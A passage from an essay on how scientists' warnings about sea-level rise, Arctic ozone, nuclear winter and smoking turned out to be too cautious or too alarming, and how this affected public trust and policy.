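They also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, who had helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, spoke of a "crying wolf principle" and suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios were worse than the published ones. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought each report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the attacks on Ben Santer, lead author of the 1995 chapter that attributed warming to human activity. These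 accounts from people close to the process are useful, but a few recollections cannot show how much any estimate changed.

James Hansen, whose 1988 projections ran too warm, had made a similar complaint earlier in *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (Hansen, 2007). He argued that scientists fear "crying wolf" more than "fiddling while Rome burns", because the embarrassment of a false alarm comes sooner than the harm from silence. He described a court case in which a lawyer asked him to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century. He couldn't, although glaciologists had told him in private that they were deeply concerned.

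He also described what he called the "John Mercer effect". In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that the scientists who called Mercer alarmist seemed to gain authority and funding. In Hansen's *Dangerous Reticence* (2016) he recalled withdrawing a paper from a journal after an editorial board member objected that the word "dangerous" was a value judgment. (Rudner would have agreed about the word, but not that scientists must avoid it.)

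Hansen's own alternative shows why his colleagues were cautious. He supposed that the ice sheets would add 1 cm to sea level between 2005 and 2015 and that this amount would double every decade:

1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 = 511 cm

Hansen's calculation, which assumes that the rate of ice loss doubles every ten years, gives about 5 m of sea level rise by 2095. He admitted that he could not prove the doubling time, but was confident that it gave a far better estimate than a straight line. Three quarters of the rise comes in the last two decades of the projection, so measurements so far are of little use for estimating the total. Glaciologists writing on RealClimate (2008) thought it reasonable to consider very high rates, but objected to presenting such a hypothesis as a supported theory. They could not show that Hansen was wrong. His calculation is a strong argument for including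 the extreme case in the IPCC's report, but as a forecast it rests almost entirely on the assumed doubling time.

### The Arctic ozone warning of 1992

Brysse and colleagues' clearest example of scientists suffering for a false alarm comes from a different environmental problem, the thinning of the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 scientists reported that the layer was thinning drastically over Antarctica each spring, and after further research they attributed this to chlorine from CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs.

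Physics Today's *Arctic Measurements Indicate the Chilly Prospect of Ozone Depletion* (1992) reported that a NASA-led expedition that January had found levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic comparable to those in the Antarctic winter. This compound is a sign that ozone destruction may follow. The scientists were alarmed enough to announce preliminary results in early February, a month earlier than planned according to Time's *The Ozone Vanishes*. They warned that parts of the northern United States, Canada, Europe and Russia might temporarily lose as much as 40% of their ozone.

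The warning was that the loss would be that large only if cold polar air persisted into spring, when sunlight returns. *U.S. May Hasten Chemical Ban to Help Ozone*, in the Los Angeles Times, included this condition, but a Science News headline, *Northern Ozone Hole Deemed Likely* (1992), omitted it. The Senate voted 96 to 0 to end CFC production sooner, and President Bush moved the American deadline to an earlier date.

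Then the Arctic stratosphere warmed. JPL's *Ozone-Destroying Chlorine Exist Longer This Year Than Last* (1993) dates the warming to late January, a few days before the announcement. The icy clouds on which the damaging reactions take place disappeared, and the ozone loss came to about 10%, according to the environmental newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News. NASA called that significant but said it was not a "hole".

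*The Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf to serve an environmental ideology. *The Wall Street Journal* called the affair another blow to the agency's credibility, and a scientist at another federal agency compared NASA to Chicken Little. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) described the senators as "Spooked by NASA". An unnamed NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell".

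The 1992 warning of an Arctic ozone hole was a false alarm, judged by its outcome. It was still reasonable on the evidence of early February, because the chemistry was right and the scientists could not reliably predict the polar weather weeks ahead. Their fallback claim was weaker. Time reported that if the hole did not open in 1992, it could easily do so within a year or two, but the Arctic had no ozone loss comparable to an Antarctic hole until 2011. The precaution was fairly cheap, since governments had already agreed to phase out CFCs and were only doing it sooner.

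Any damage to NASA's credibility is harder to establish. The attacks came mostly from conservative newspapers, and none of these accounts includes a measure of public opinion. The effect on the scientists is clearer. Chlorine stayed high for longer the next winter, but the JPL release raised no new alarm and quoted a scientist saying, "We do not see an obvious Arctic ozone hole". A history of the agency's ozone work on NASA's website (2023) concludes that an agency in the lead "gets burned" when later events make its warning look premature.

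Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable case in which environmentalists had attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. That was probably true of ozone in 1992, but it is less true of climate change. Hansen and others publicly criticised the 2007 sea-level range, and Spratt was still raising the issue in *Is scientific reticence hindering climate understanding?* (2025).

### Where climate warnings were too high

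The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming than followed, and its middle projection for sea level was also too high. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge this, but they studied mainly the working group on physical science. The IPCC's best-known exaggeration came from the working group on effects, whose 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The claim had no sound scientific basis, and glaciers of that size could not melt so fast. The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010.

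This was clearly over-warning. It also shows a limit of the overlap mechanism, which can lower an estimate only if the experts who doubt it take part. The sentence appeared deep in a regional chapter and was not in the summary that governments approve line by line.

Individual scientists have made bolder forecasts that proved wrong. After Arctic sea ice reached a record low in 2012, the Cambridge physicist Peter Wadhams predicted that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016. Millions of square kilometres remained in both years. Brysse and colleagues were right that the ice had shrunk faster than the models simulated, but extrapolating that trend to zero gave a worse forecast than the models did.

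A longer dispute concerns the IPCC's highest emissions scenario, RCP8.5. Many studies presented it as "business as usual", the world without climate policy. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that this was misleading, because the scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100. Its defenders replied that it closely matched total emissions up to 2020 and remained useful for studying extreme risks. A study can use RCP8.5 to explore what would happen if emissions were very high, but it over-warns if it presents that as the expected future, even if its climate model is good. Brysse and colleagues had counted the fast growth of emissions before the 2008 financial crisis as a sign that scientists had underestimated the problem. Emissions grew much more slowly in the following decade, so that growth is now much weaker evidence of underestimation.

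Several of the climate models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report also warmed more in response to carbon dioxide than other evidence supported. In the past the IPCC had averaged all the models, but this time it checked them against observed warming and gave a narrower range. Researchers who still average all the models can overstate future warming, as Hausfather and other scientists have warned.

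In 2021 David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University published a collection of 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970. The dates given in 48 of them had already passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty. Rode and Fischbeck reasonably warn that such forecasts undermine trust, but their list is a poor measure of climate science. It includes predictions by public figures who were not scientists, and a prediction of the apocalypse can only be counted after its date if it was wrong. Hausfather and colleagues' check of published temperature models is a much better guide to the scientists' record. They found that 14 of 17 models were consistent with observations after correcting for forcing.

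Climate scientists have both understated and overstated climate harms. Understatement was most common in consensus reports on processes that nobody could model well. The overstatements came mainly from individuals who extended a trend, from a poorly checked chapter, and from assumptions about emissions and highly sensitive models.

### What happened to credibility

Critics have long used one quotation from the climatologist Stephen Schneider as proof that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose. He said that scientists who want media coverage "have to offer up scary scenarios" and make little mention of their doubts. In the full passage, he described a "double ethical bind". Scientists must tell the whole truth, with every caveat, but they also want to reduce a serious danger, and journalists have no room for the caveats. He said that each scientist has to decide on the right balance between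 being effective and being honest, and he hoped that this meant being both.

The shortened quotation misrepresents him by turning a dilemma into a recommendation. Still, someone deciding how far to trust a warning could fairly worry about a scientist who speaks of balancing honesty against anything.

In November 2009, somebody stole more than a thousand emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and put them online. Critics picked out phrases that seemed to show scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries in Britain and the United States found no fabrication, though the main British inquiry faulted the researchers for not being open enough.

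Yale and George Mason universities surveyed Americans before and after the theft. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in early 2010, and the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about it fell from 83% to 74%. Anthony Leiserowitz, who led the Yale work, and his colleagues concluded that the emails had contributed to the declines, but that the loss of trust was mainly among people with conservative politics or strongly individualistic values. American unemployment also rose between the surveys, from under 7% to nearly 10%, so the size of the emails' effect is uncertain. By September 2012 the share who thought the planet was warming was back to 70%.

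The party gap lasted. In 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 70% of liberal Democrats but only 15% of conservative Republicans trusted climate scientists a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change. In a Pew survey from October 2024, 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. That question was about scientists in general, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier one.

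Errors in the projections explain little of the fall in trust or the gap between the parties. The largest measured fall followed a theft of private emails, at a time when temperatures were broadly in line with projections and the sea was rising faster than the IPCC had said. A failed forecast is equally wrong for readers of both parties, so it cannot by itself produce a gap between them. Party leaders and commentators told their followers very different things about climate science, and companies with an interest in fossil fuels had paid to spread doubt. Scientists played a smaller part, but the glacier error and their lack of openness gave hostile critics real faults to cite.

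## How the nuclear winter scenario became a public prediction

Scientists cannot check predictions of nuclear winter against measurements, as they can check old climate projections against thermometers and tide gauges, because the war it depends on has never happened. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that experiments could not settle the question, "at least not more than once". Every estimate therefore comes from a chain of calculations, each using the result of the one before.

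### From burning cities to a cold summer

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, divides the chain into stages. Researchers first have to assume how many weapons explode, how powerful they are and what they hit. Then they estimate the fires, which depend on the weather, on how much there is to burn, and on whether separate fires merge into a firestorm, a huge blaze that sucks in air from all sides and sends it up in one column.

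Part of the burnt material becomes soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes some of it out. The rest rises with the heat and may climb further as the sun warms the dark particles, a process called self-lofting. Soot in the lower atmosphere falls out within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, can stay there for years. Winds spread it around the globe, less sunlight reaches the ground, and the land cools.

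The amounts at each stage multiply. Sagan listed what he and his colleagues had assumed for their main scenario, and the smoke from cities can be worked out from his figures:

inner cities: 12,000 km² × 10 g of fuel per cm² × 1.1% turned to smoke ≈ 13 million tonnes

suburbs: 230,000 km² × 1.5 g of fuel per cm² × 3.6% turned to smoke ≈ 124 million tonnes

The total is about 137 million tonnes of smoke. Sagan put the threshold for severe climate effects at roughly 100 million. If the area, the fuel and the smoke fraction were all 30% lower, the total would be 47 million tonnes, less than half the threshold. If all three were 30% higher, it would be about 300 million. Errors in separate estimates often cancel out, so the real spread should be narrower. But these are only three of the numbers in the calculation, which does not yet include rain, lofting or climate.

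### The 1983 paper

The idea of nuclear winter came partly from Mars, where the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in 1971 during a planet-wide dust storm. Sagan and his colleagues saw that the dust warmed the upper air and cooled the ground. They applied the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth, and their results roughly matched the measured cooling. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would also produce enormous amounts of smoke.

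In *Nuclear winter* (1983), Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan combined these pieces in a computer model and ran it on several dozen possible wars, ranging from 100 to 10,000 megatons. (A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.) The paper is usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Their main scenario was a 5,000-megaton war between the United States and the Soviet Union, with about 10,400 explosions. They found that many wars of several thousand megatons could reduce sunlight to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C. In their model, even 100 megatons exploded over city centres could keep the land below freezing for months.

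The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to carry smoke away or bring in warmth from the sea. Sagan acknowledged this and reported preliminary estimates that winds might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30%. He left that correction out "to provide a small margin of safety". People can add a margin of safety by preparing for more cold than forecast, so it is a poor reason to increase the predicted cooling. However, Sagan also left out two effects that might have made the cold last longer.

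The 100-megaton result was the most surprising and the most fragile. For that scenario, the team assumed that 3.3% of the burnt material in inner cities became smoke, three times the share in their main scenario. According to the paper's abstract, the threshold for major effects "may be very low", but Sagan (1983) wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, published in the popular magazine *Parade*, that it "is very low".

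### Sagan goes to the press first

The *Parade* article reached more than 10 million American homes on 30 October 1983. The team presented its findings at a Washington conference over the next two days, but *Science* did not publish the paper until 23 December. Before the article appeared, nearly 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a closed meeting in April, and the journal had accepted the paper. But for almost eight weeks, scientists who had not been involved could read the conclusions in a Sunday magazine but could not check the details.

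Sagan believed nuclear war was the greatest threat to humanity, while some officials in the Reagan administration thought it was winnable. According to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, he thought that changing their minds would take his fame as well as the science. He also distrusted scientific caution on this subject, because earlier experts had underestimated radioactive fallout and overlooked damage to the ozone layer. He asked his readers what counted as conservative with billions of lives at stake. Hansen later made much the same complaint about sea level. Sagan's argument is a reasonable one for publishing a frightening estimate, but earlier mistakes about fallout cannot show whether an estimate of soot is too low.

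Sagan conceded in the article that the team might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder. But he also wrote that the overall conclusion "seems to be agreed upon", leaving only "points of detail" in dispute. That was too strong a claim to base on a one-column model.

His fame also led people to see the theory as his. The planetary scientist David Grinspoon, whose father was a close friend of Sagan's, writes that Sagan contributed little of the science in TTAPS, and that the team needed him mainly to handle the controversy. But Sagan debated nuclear winter before Congress and discussed it with the Pope, so people judged the theory partly by whether they liked him. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) criticised the publicity, and many scientists resented it too, much as critics now accuse some researchers who warn about AI of seeking attention. A hostile blog post,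 *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), repeats two of the harshest comments. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember, and the climatologist Kerry Emanuel said the subject was notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". Rathjens knew the work, since Sagan had thanked him, among others, for discussing or reviewing a draft of the *Foreign Affairs* article.

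### Nuclear autumn

The most important correction came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, who had at first found similar results. Schneider was the climatologist who spoke of "scary scenarios." In 1984 they and Curt Covey had published *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, which used a three-dimensional model and found that temperatures in the middle of continents could drop well below freezing within days, even in summer.

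Two years later Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, reported much milder results from an improved model that included oceans, which release stored heat, and rain that removed more of the smoke. In the model, a war in July cooled land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of roughly 12°C, about a third of the drop in the main TTAPS scenario. They wrote that the theory's apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low" probability, and they saw no plausible threshold at which severe effects would begin. People soon called this version "nuclear autumn".

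The name "nuclear autumn" makes Thompson and Schneider's scenario sound milder than it was. They had greatly weakened the case for human extinction, but a 12°C drop in July could still cause a famine. Sagan had reported that a cooling of 12°C to 15°C would by itself wipe out American wheat and corn production.

Critics went much further than the revision justified. In a November 1986 *Wall Street Journal* article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, Seitz (1986) opened with Sagan's own statement that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" and declared the theory dead. That same month, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986), published in *Nature*, compared the published estimates for each factor that determines how much sunlight the smoke blocks. The estimates varied so widely that the effects on the climate could be minor or massive,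 so this evidence neither proved the theory nor ruled it out.

Browne (1990), in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*, reported that the TTAPS scientists had lowered their estimates. But Scouras and colleagues note that improved models from the early 1990s still predicted average cooling of 10°C to 20°C over land.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces began setting fire to Kuwait's oil wells. On 22 January Sagan said on the television programme *Nightline* that the fires' effects would be very similar to those of Tambora, the Indonesian volcano whose 1815 eruption cooled the world by about 1°C and caused "the year without a summer" in Europe and North America. He said crop failures and starvation seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere.

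Turco had calculated a smaller effect. Discover (1992) reported that he expected the fires to produce less than 1% of the smoke of a full-scale nuclear war. The Middle East might cool by up to 5°F (about 3°C), and the smoke over the rest of the Northern Hemisphere would be too thin to notice. The main worry was the Asian monsoon. Each summer the Tibetan plateau warms, and the air rising from it draws in wet air from the ocean. If smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the rains might fail and hundreds of millions of people might have nothing to harvest.

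That worry gave Sagan some basis for his warning about South Asia, but his suggestion that a large part of the hemisphere might suffer went well beyond Turco's figures. Other forecasters expected much smaller effects. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist at a California think tank, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only two miles, and British and German teams predicted local cooling with no effect on the monsoon.

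They were closer to the truth. Temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20°F (11°C) below normal, and Bahrain, 150 miles away, had its coldest May on record. The monsoon arrived, although one researcher wondered whether the smoke had shifted some of the rain. Most of the smoke stayed at about two miles, and none rose above about four miles.

The smoke behaved differently for several reasons. Some of the wells gave off white smoke, possibly because it contained salt or water vapour, so the smoke as a whole was only about half as dark as expected. It absorbed less sunlight and therefore rose less. The particles also mixed with water, which scientists had expected them to repel, so rain probably removed them faster. Firefighters put out the last fire on 6 November, although some early estimates had allowed up to three years.

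Sagan's forecast was a false alarm, and it was also over-warning, since it went beyond his colleague Turco's calculation. Turco's projection was conditional, and assumed that the fires would burn for a long time and that the smoke would be dark and rise high. Sagan had about two minutes on *Nightline*, and viewers heard that Kuwait would be like Tambora. Turco blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out, and you get saddled with one prediction". Viewers had no way of knowing which assumption had failed, so the whole forecast looked like one famous man's mistake.

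Television only partly explains how the scenario became a prediction. Sagan could have said "if the smoke rises high enough" in about two seconds, and he chose the comparison with Tambora himself. He later listed the forecast among his own errors in *The Demon-Haunted World*.

The Kuwait oil fires were a useful test of only some steps in the nuclear winter theory. Turco and his colleagues had based their figures for smoke and self-lofting on small experimental fires, and researchers concluded that those figures needed revising. But a firestorm in a city might push soot much higher than the smoke from Kuwait's oil wells. That smoke never reached the stratosphere, so the fires could not show what soot does there.

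### Why governments lost interest

In the 1980s officials took nuclear winter more seriously than its later reputation suggests. Congress held several hearings and required the Defense Department to report on the subject. In its 1986 report *Nuclear Winter*, the GAO, Congress's auditing agency, called it a plausible theory with numerous uncertainties. According to a Retro Report transcript, President Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in February 1985 while explaining that many reputable scientists thought nobody could win a nuclear war.

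An internal 1983 study at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had also estimated that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive text reposted by Portside (2024). In public, some of Livermore's leading scientists accused the theory's supporters of playing politics. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the physicist Edward Teller called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not deny that a war might cool the climate, and argued only that the uncertainties were too large to know whether it would.

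Sagan, Reagan and the Defense Department each used the theory to support what they already wanted. Sagan called for cutting the world's arsenals, then about 50,000 weapons, below the threshold for nuclear winter, which he put between 500 and 2,000 warheads. His argument relied heavily on that threshold, one of the weakest parts of the science. Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his planned missile defences, and the Defense Department said it strengthened the case for deterrence.

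Scouras and colleagues reviewed the scientific and policy literature to find out why government interest faded. They attribute this mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to impractical policy proposals, unresolved uncertainties and the mixing of science with politics, which they trace to the *Parade* article. The timing only partly fits their main explanation. They found that publications had already fallen to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. Relations between the superpowers were improving by then, but the 1986 revision and the end of the first rush of work probably contributed too. Scouras and colleagues also point out that the end of the Cold War explains the lack of interest less well as fears of nuclear war return.

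Their review left out public opinion, so it cannot show whether people trusted scientists less afterwards. The clearest harm was to relations between scientists and their political opponents. According to Smithsonian magazine, physicists who supported Reagan's missile defences founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 and pressed news organisations to "balance" critical coverage. The institute later used the same tactics against climate scientists, most of whom had nothing to do with Sagan's article.

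### The question reopens

Research revived in 2007, when Toon and the climatologist Alan Robock led studies of a much smaller war between India and Pakistan. Scientists at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, and at Livermore later modelled the same war. Scouras and colleagues summarise the results:

| Study | Effect of an India–Pakistan war |
|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | Global cooling of 1.25°C that lasts for years |
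| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Global cooling of 1.1°C in the first year and 1.6°C at its worst |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | Modest changes for a few years and no nuclear winter |
| Livermore, 2020 | More cooling than Los Alamos found, but shorter than Mills and colleagues found |

The Los Alamos team used the same climate model as Mills and colleagues, but the two groups differed over how high the smoke would rise. That depended mainly on how much fuel they assumed a city contains and whether a firestorm would form. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the fire Los Alamos modelled was not typical of the mass fires that an attack on crowded cities would cause. For a large American–Russian war, Robock's group still found a global average cooling of 7°C to 8°C that lasted for years, though this figure is not directly comparable with the land temperatures in TTAPS.

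In 2021 Congress asked for an independent review, which a National Academies committee published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee ran no models of its own. It found that scientists understand the climate system fairly well, but know much less about how a war would unfold and how cities would burn. It called the removal of smoke particles by rain "a major unknown", more than thirty years after rain had upset the Kuwait forecasts. Because uncertainty builds up at each step from war to climate, the committee concluded that nobody can yet put precise numbers on the effects of any given war. It also noted that many earlier studies had assumed far larger wars than today's arsenals make plausible, and recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results.

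Ross sees a split by employer: university scientists mostly find severe cooling, and weapons laboratories mostly question it. He suspects that the laboratories' interests affect their judgment. The Livermore result of 2020 fits this pattern poorly because it fell between the two camps. Scouras and colleagues worry about the other side. So few people study nuclear winter that a paper's reviewers may come from the same small group as the people who wrote it, so several agreeing studies may be weaker evidence than they appear.

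Scientists have not resolved the original claim that a large nuclear war could cool the planet enough to cause disaster far from the fighting, so nuclear winter is not simply a case of over-warning. Sagan did over-warn about Kuwait, and in 1983 he claimed more agreement and a firmer threshold than the evidence supported. But most published studies still predict serious cooling after a large war, and Ross reports that scientists largely agree on what would happen if enough soot reached the upper atmosphere. They disagree about whether it would get there. A United Nations panel expects to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

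## How the tobacco warning was delayed and disputed

Nobody now seriously disputes the warning about cigarettes, whereas the one about nuclear winter is still unsettled. Researchers had strong evidence that smoking was harmful by the mid-1950s, but official bodies did not plainly warn the public until the 1960s. Tobacco companies prolonged the delay by demanding a certainty that no study could provide. Much later, after health bodies had won the main argument, some anti-smoking researchers made exaggerated claims.

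### The first studies

Lung cancer was once rare. Berridge (2007) reports in *Medicine and the Public* that new cases among British men over 45 rose sixfold between 1930 and 1945. Some doctors suspected that better diagnosis or car exhaust was the cause of the rise. Two German studies had pointed to cigarettes in 1939 and 1943, but English-speaking researchers rarely cited them until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*.

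In 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council commissioned a case-control study, which compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill and the physician Richard Doll interviewed patients in London hospitals. Their 1950 results for men were:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Men with lung cancer | 647 | 2 |
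| Men of the same ages with other diseases | 622 | 27 |

Among the men with lung cancer, 647 smoked and 2 did not, which gives odds of about 324 to 1. Among the other men, 622 smoked and 27 did not, which gives odds of about 23 to 1. The first odds are 14 times the second, and for a rare disease this means that smokers are roughly 14 times as likely to get it. But if four of the cancer patients had been non-smokers instead of two, the ratio would have been only 7.

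Ernst Wynder, an American medical student, and the surgeon Evarts Graham published a similar study the same year. Of 605 men with lung cancer, 96.5% had smoked at least moderately heavily for many years, compared with 73.7% of other male patients. Doll later recalled that the head of the Medical Research Council had asked him and Hill to repeat their study outside London before publishing. They published once the American paper appeared.

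Critics could object that sick people might misremember how much they had smoked. Cohort studies avoid this problem by recording people's habits first and then tracking who dies. In 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to all the doctors in Britain and began a 50-year study of the 40,701 who joined, as *Epidemiological science and cancer control* describes. By 1956, lung cancer was killing 1.66 per 1,000 of the heaviest smokers each year and 0.07 per 1,000 of the non-smokers, a ratio of about 24. In 1950 Doll and Hill had suggested that the ratio might be about 50, which was probably too high.

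Their early estimate of the danger was much too low. After 20 years they put a lifelong smoker's chance of dying from smoking at one in four, but after longer follow-up they raised it to one in two, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Fifty years since Smoking and health* (2012).

### What the official bodies waited for

The British government had commissioned the research through its own council but took seven years to accept the result. In 1954 the health minister told Parliament that there was a connection, but not a simple one. The ministry unambiguously supported Doll and Hill's conclusion only in June 1957, after the Medical Research Council issued its own report.

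Doctors' leaders were just as reluctant. In November 1956 a hospital specialist asked the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, to make a statement on smoking. Its president, Lord Brain, replied that every doctor must already know the research and that he doubted whether the College should advise the public. Brain did not dispute the evidence, so the College's silence was a case of warning too little.

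His successor, Robert Platt, who wanted to modernise the profession, set up a committee in 1959. Its members decided to address the public directly. They left air pollution for a separate report, partly because it might detract from the argument about smoking. When the committee published its report in March 1962, the College hired a public relations consultant and held its first press conference.

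Charles Fletcher, the committee's secretary, later recalled that a reporter there had played down a heavy smoker's annual risk of lung cancer at 55 as "only one in 23". Platt asked whether he would fly with an airline that crashed one plane in 23. The figure can't have been an annual risk. About one in 600 of Doll and Hill's heaviest smokers died of lung cancer each year, and although the rate was higher at 55, it was far below one in 23.

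The report sold more than 33,000 copies in Britain by the autumn of 1963, but the government did little. Ministers worried about votes and tax revenue, and Lord Hailsham told the manufacturers that it was "not the government's purpose to induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits". Cigarette advertising on British television ended in 1965, and health warnings appeared on packets in 1971.

American officials warned sooner but had less effect. The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health's *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions* gives the sequence. A study group that formed in June 1956 reviewed 16 studies and concluded that heavy smoking caused lung cancer. The Surgeon General, who heads the US Public Health Service, said in July 1957 that "excessive smoking" was one of the causes of lung cancer, and in November 1959 that smoking was the main reason for its increase.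 Two weeks later, an editorial in the journal that had published the November statement told doctors that neither side had enough evidence for an all-or-nothing position.

In 1961 four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on smoking. Surgeon General Luther Terry instead set up an expert committee in 1962, and he let the tobacco industry's lobby help choose its members. Any organisation consulted could veto a candidate without giving a reason, and they were especially careful to exclude anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. The ten members were to judge only how large the danger was and leave recommendations to a later stage.

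Terry's rules kept scientific advocates out of the assessment, which made its conclusion hard to dismiss as campaigning. But they also excluded anyone who had already examined the evidence and warned the public, and the review took another year and a half.

### How the 1964 committee reasoned

The industry's favourite scientific objection was that something else might explain the association between smoking and cancer. Ronald Fisher, a famous statistician who advised the tobacco manufacturers, suggested that an inherited trait might make people both inclined to smoke and prone to cancer.

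In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how much such a trait would have to explain. Suppose smoking is harmless, and the trait multiplies the risk of cancer by k. If a share a of smokers and a share b of non-smokers have the trait, smokers will appear to have this many times the risk of non-smokers:

(1 + a(k − 1)) ÷ (1 + b(k − 1))

However much a trait raises the risk of lung cancer, it can't on its own produce a ninefold difference between smokers and non-smokers unless it is more than nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had the trait, over 90% of smokers would need it. It would also have to be more common in heavy smokers than in light ones, and nobody had found a trait like that.

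The committee's general method appears in the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health's *Criteria for Judgment*. Members first asked whether an association was real, and then judged whether it was causal by five criteria, none of them sufficient alone. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a historical study, gives some of the figures they had for lung cancer:

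| Criterion | Evidence on lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Consistency | 23 of 25 case-control studies found a statistically significant link |
| Strength | In seven cohort studies, smokers died of it about 10.8 times as often as non-smokers |
| Specificity | The link was much stronger than for most other diseases |
| Timing | People usually start smoking decades before the cancer appears |
| Coherence | The risk rose with the number of cigarettes and fell after people quit |

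The historical study found that strength and coherence seemed to matter most. Specificity was the weakest point because smoking was also linked to heart disease, bronchitis and many other illnesses, and some critics were suspicious of the claim that one habit caused so many.

The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers. The company had compared its workers with the general public, which includes people too ill to work, and it didn't know which of the workers smoked.

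Members of Surgeon General Luther Terry's advisory committee argued at length over the word "cause". They chose it over "factor" and "determinant" because it was in ordinary use, and explained that they did not mean smoking was the only cause. In January 1964 they concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and that the danger called for "appropriate remedial action". According to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, Terry released the report on a Saturday to limit the effect on the stock market and get coverage in the Sunday papers.

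### Selling doubt

The companies had started organising ten years earlier. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* describes how the heads of the largest American tobacco firms met the public relations company Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to the cancer research. On 4 January 1954 the firms published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, reaching an estimated 43 million people.

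In a statement that an industry archive dates to January 4, 1954, tobacco companies cited "distinguished authorities" who said that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer and no agreement about what the cause was. The companies did not deny that smoking might be dangerous, and they promised to pay for research. Some of these authorities had actually accepted that smoking might cause cancer and had only asked for more research.

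The "no proof" line was correct in a strict sense, and careful scientists kept writing sentences that seemed to support it. In 1950 Doll and Hill wrote that an association did not necessarily mean smoking caused cancer, then considered the other explanations and rejected them. The 1964 committee wrote, "Statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship in an association." It explained in the next sentence that causation is a matter of judgment, but anyone who quoted only the first sentence could use the committee's words against its conclusion.

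Small qualifications could also mislead smokers. The Surgeon General's phrase "excessive smoking" was accurate about where the evidence was strongest, but it let ordinary smokers assume he meant somebody else. In a 1970 survey for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, 68% of smokers answered "true" or "don't know" to the statement that smoking in moderation was safe.

The companies demanded conclusive evidence that cigarettes were harmful, but in the Frank Statement they simply declared their belief that cigarettes were "not injurious to health". In terms of inductive risk, they considered the harm of a false alarm but not of a miss. Their own scientists were less sceptical. A Reynolds chemist who reviewed the research in 1953 concluded that it tended to confirm the link between smoking and lung cancer. A British American Tobacco scientist who toured laboratories in the United States and Canada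 in 1958 reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused the disease.

In 1969 a tobacco executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". In 1972 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described its strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The promised research mostly avoided the question of smoking and health. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the industry's research council, only one in six said their work had anything to do with it.

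### Counting the deaths

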